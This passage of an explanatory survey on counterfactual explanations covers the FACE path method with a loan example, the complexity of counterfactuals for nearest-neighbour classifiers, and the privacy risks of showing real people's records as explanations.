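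2. It gives each link a weight, such as the length of the link times −log p̂, where p̂ is the estimated density at the midpoint. Links through sparsely populated regions therefore cost more.
3. It selects as possible targets the records where the model predicts the desired class with enough confidence and the density is high enough.
4. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to find the target with the lowest total weight along the way.

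(As printed, the pseudocode for the first step joins forbidden pairs instead of separating them, contrary to the explanation in the text.)

In the loan example, suppose ε is 0.7 and the bank also has records of two people the model would refuse, at (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.7). The approved applicant at (0.9, 1.3) is 1.58 from (0, 0), too far for one step. The path through the two other records has steps of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.67, so FACE accepts it. Without the record at (0.6, 0.7), the last step would be 1.08 and FACE would find no solution. Requiring a path therefore means that a solution is no longer guaranteed to exist.

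The method's results depend heavily on its settings. On artificial data, linking each point to 2 neighbours with a maximum step of 0.25 produced no counterfactual. With 4 neighbours and steps of up to 0.35, the method found a counterfactual that the paper calls good, and with 10 neighbours and steps of up to 0.80 it found a bad one. The paper also shows two paths that turn an image of a 0 into an 8, but it has no numerical results on real data. Isa and colleagues do not provide these results either, because the method they call FACE returns the nearest training case in the target class without looking for a path.

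The idea also relies on the untested assumption that a person could move along a path that joins records of different people. Perhaps nobody in the data has done so. Poyiadzi and colleagues leave it to future work to compare their counterfactuals with changes that really happen.

FACE can also need a lot of memory. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), the memory used by the implementation in CARLA, a library of counterfactual methods, grows with the square of the number of records. For 50,000 customers, it would need 2.5 billion entries, so the researchers used only a sample of the data. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) avoids a graph of the whole dataset by building a path towards a known counterfactual. It measures density along each step instead of only at the midpoint. *Actionable Counterfactual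 Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) adds up the negative log-likelihood along a continuous path, weighted by length.

### Counterfactuals for nearest-neighbour classifiers

The records discussed so far help explain a separate model, but a k-nearest-neighbour classifier uses them to make its predictions. It gives a new input the majority class among the k closest records. The nearest neighbours with the predicted class are therefore the actual basis of the prediction, but long records can still be hard to read. For this reason, *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) studies how hard it is to find the closest counterfactual among all inputs, not only the recorded ones. In one of its examples, changing 13 of an image's 784 pixels changes the prediction of a classifier with k = 1 from 4 to 9.

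The difficulty depends on the distance. With L2 distance, an input z is at least as close to record a as to record c when

(a − c)·z ≥ ½(a − c)·(a + c)

This is a linear condition, so the boundary between the two records is flat. The inputs with a given prediction fill a collection of flat-sided regions. A program can find the nearest point in each region by standard optimisation and keep the closest of these points. For a fixed k, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the data. The exponent increases with k, and Barceló and colleagues give strong theoretical reasons to think this is unavoidable.

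With L1 distance, the boundaries are no longer flat, and deciding whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance is NP-complete. The problem is also NP-complete for yes-or-no features when distance is the number of features changed. The sparse counterfactuals that people might prefer are therefore hard to compute. In practice, for k = 1, solvers handled datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of records in under two minutes.

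Finding the nearest recorded case with the other prediction is easy under any of these distances. If k = 1 and x is itself one of the records, this case is at most twice as far from x as the best synthetic counterfactual. The record u that determines the prediction at a counterfactual x' is at least as close to x' as x is, so the distance from x to u is at most twice the distance from x to x'. With only two records, a refusal at (0, 0) and an approval at (0.9, 1.3), the L2 boundary is halfway between them, at (0.45, 0.65), so the approval is twice as far from the refusal as the boundary is.

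### Showing real people's records

Showing a real record as an explanation discloses somebody's data. If the refused applicant sees the age, postcode and job of the person at (0.9, 1.3), she may recognise a neighbour and learn his income and savings. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) calls such attempts to extract private attributes explanation linkage attacks, which Goethals and others (2022) studied. NICE reveals less because it shows only the copied values, though each is still an exact figure from one person's record. FACE can reveal more if the bank shows the whole path, since every point on it is another customer's record.

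One remedy is k-anonymity, which is releasing a profile only if at least k people share it. (This k is not the number of neighbours.) The bank usually has to replace exact values with ranges, which can spoil the explanation by including profiles that the model refuses. For example, an income of 0.5 to 1 and savings of 0.5 to 1.5 include the refused profile (0.5, 0.5). *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) tested k = 2 on the output of several methods. In most cases, sensitive attributes were better protected, but validity fell greatly. k-anonymity also offers no protection if all the people in a group have the same sensitive value.

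The bank could also use differentially private counterfactuals. Differential privacy adds randomness so that including or leaving out any one person hardly affects what the bank releases. The bank could then no longer show the exact nearest record, because removing that person from the data would change the answer completely.

Synthetic counterfactuals still carry a privacy risk. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts attacks designed for synthetic data to infer whether a particular person's record was in the training set. The attacks need only a set of counterfactuals, without access to the model. A nearest-neighbour explanation drawn from the training data reveals this without an attack, because it shows a record from the training set.

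The applicant who asks for an explanation may also want privacy. *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025) describes schemes that let her retrieve the exact nearest accepted record without revealing her features to the institution. Two of the schemes also let her keep secret which features she is unwilling to change. These two protect the rest of the database to different degrees, but she still receives one real person's record.
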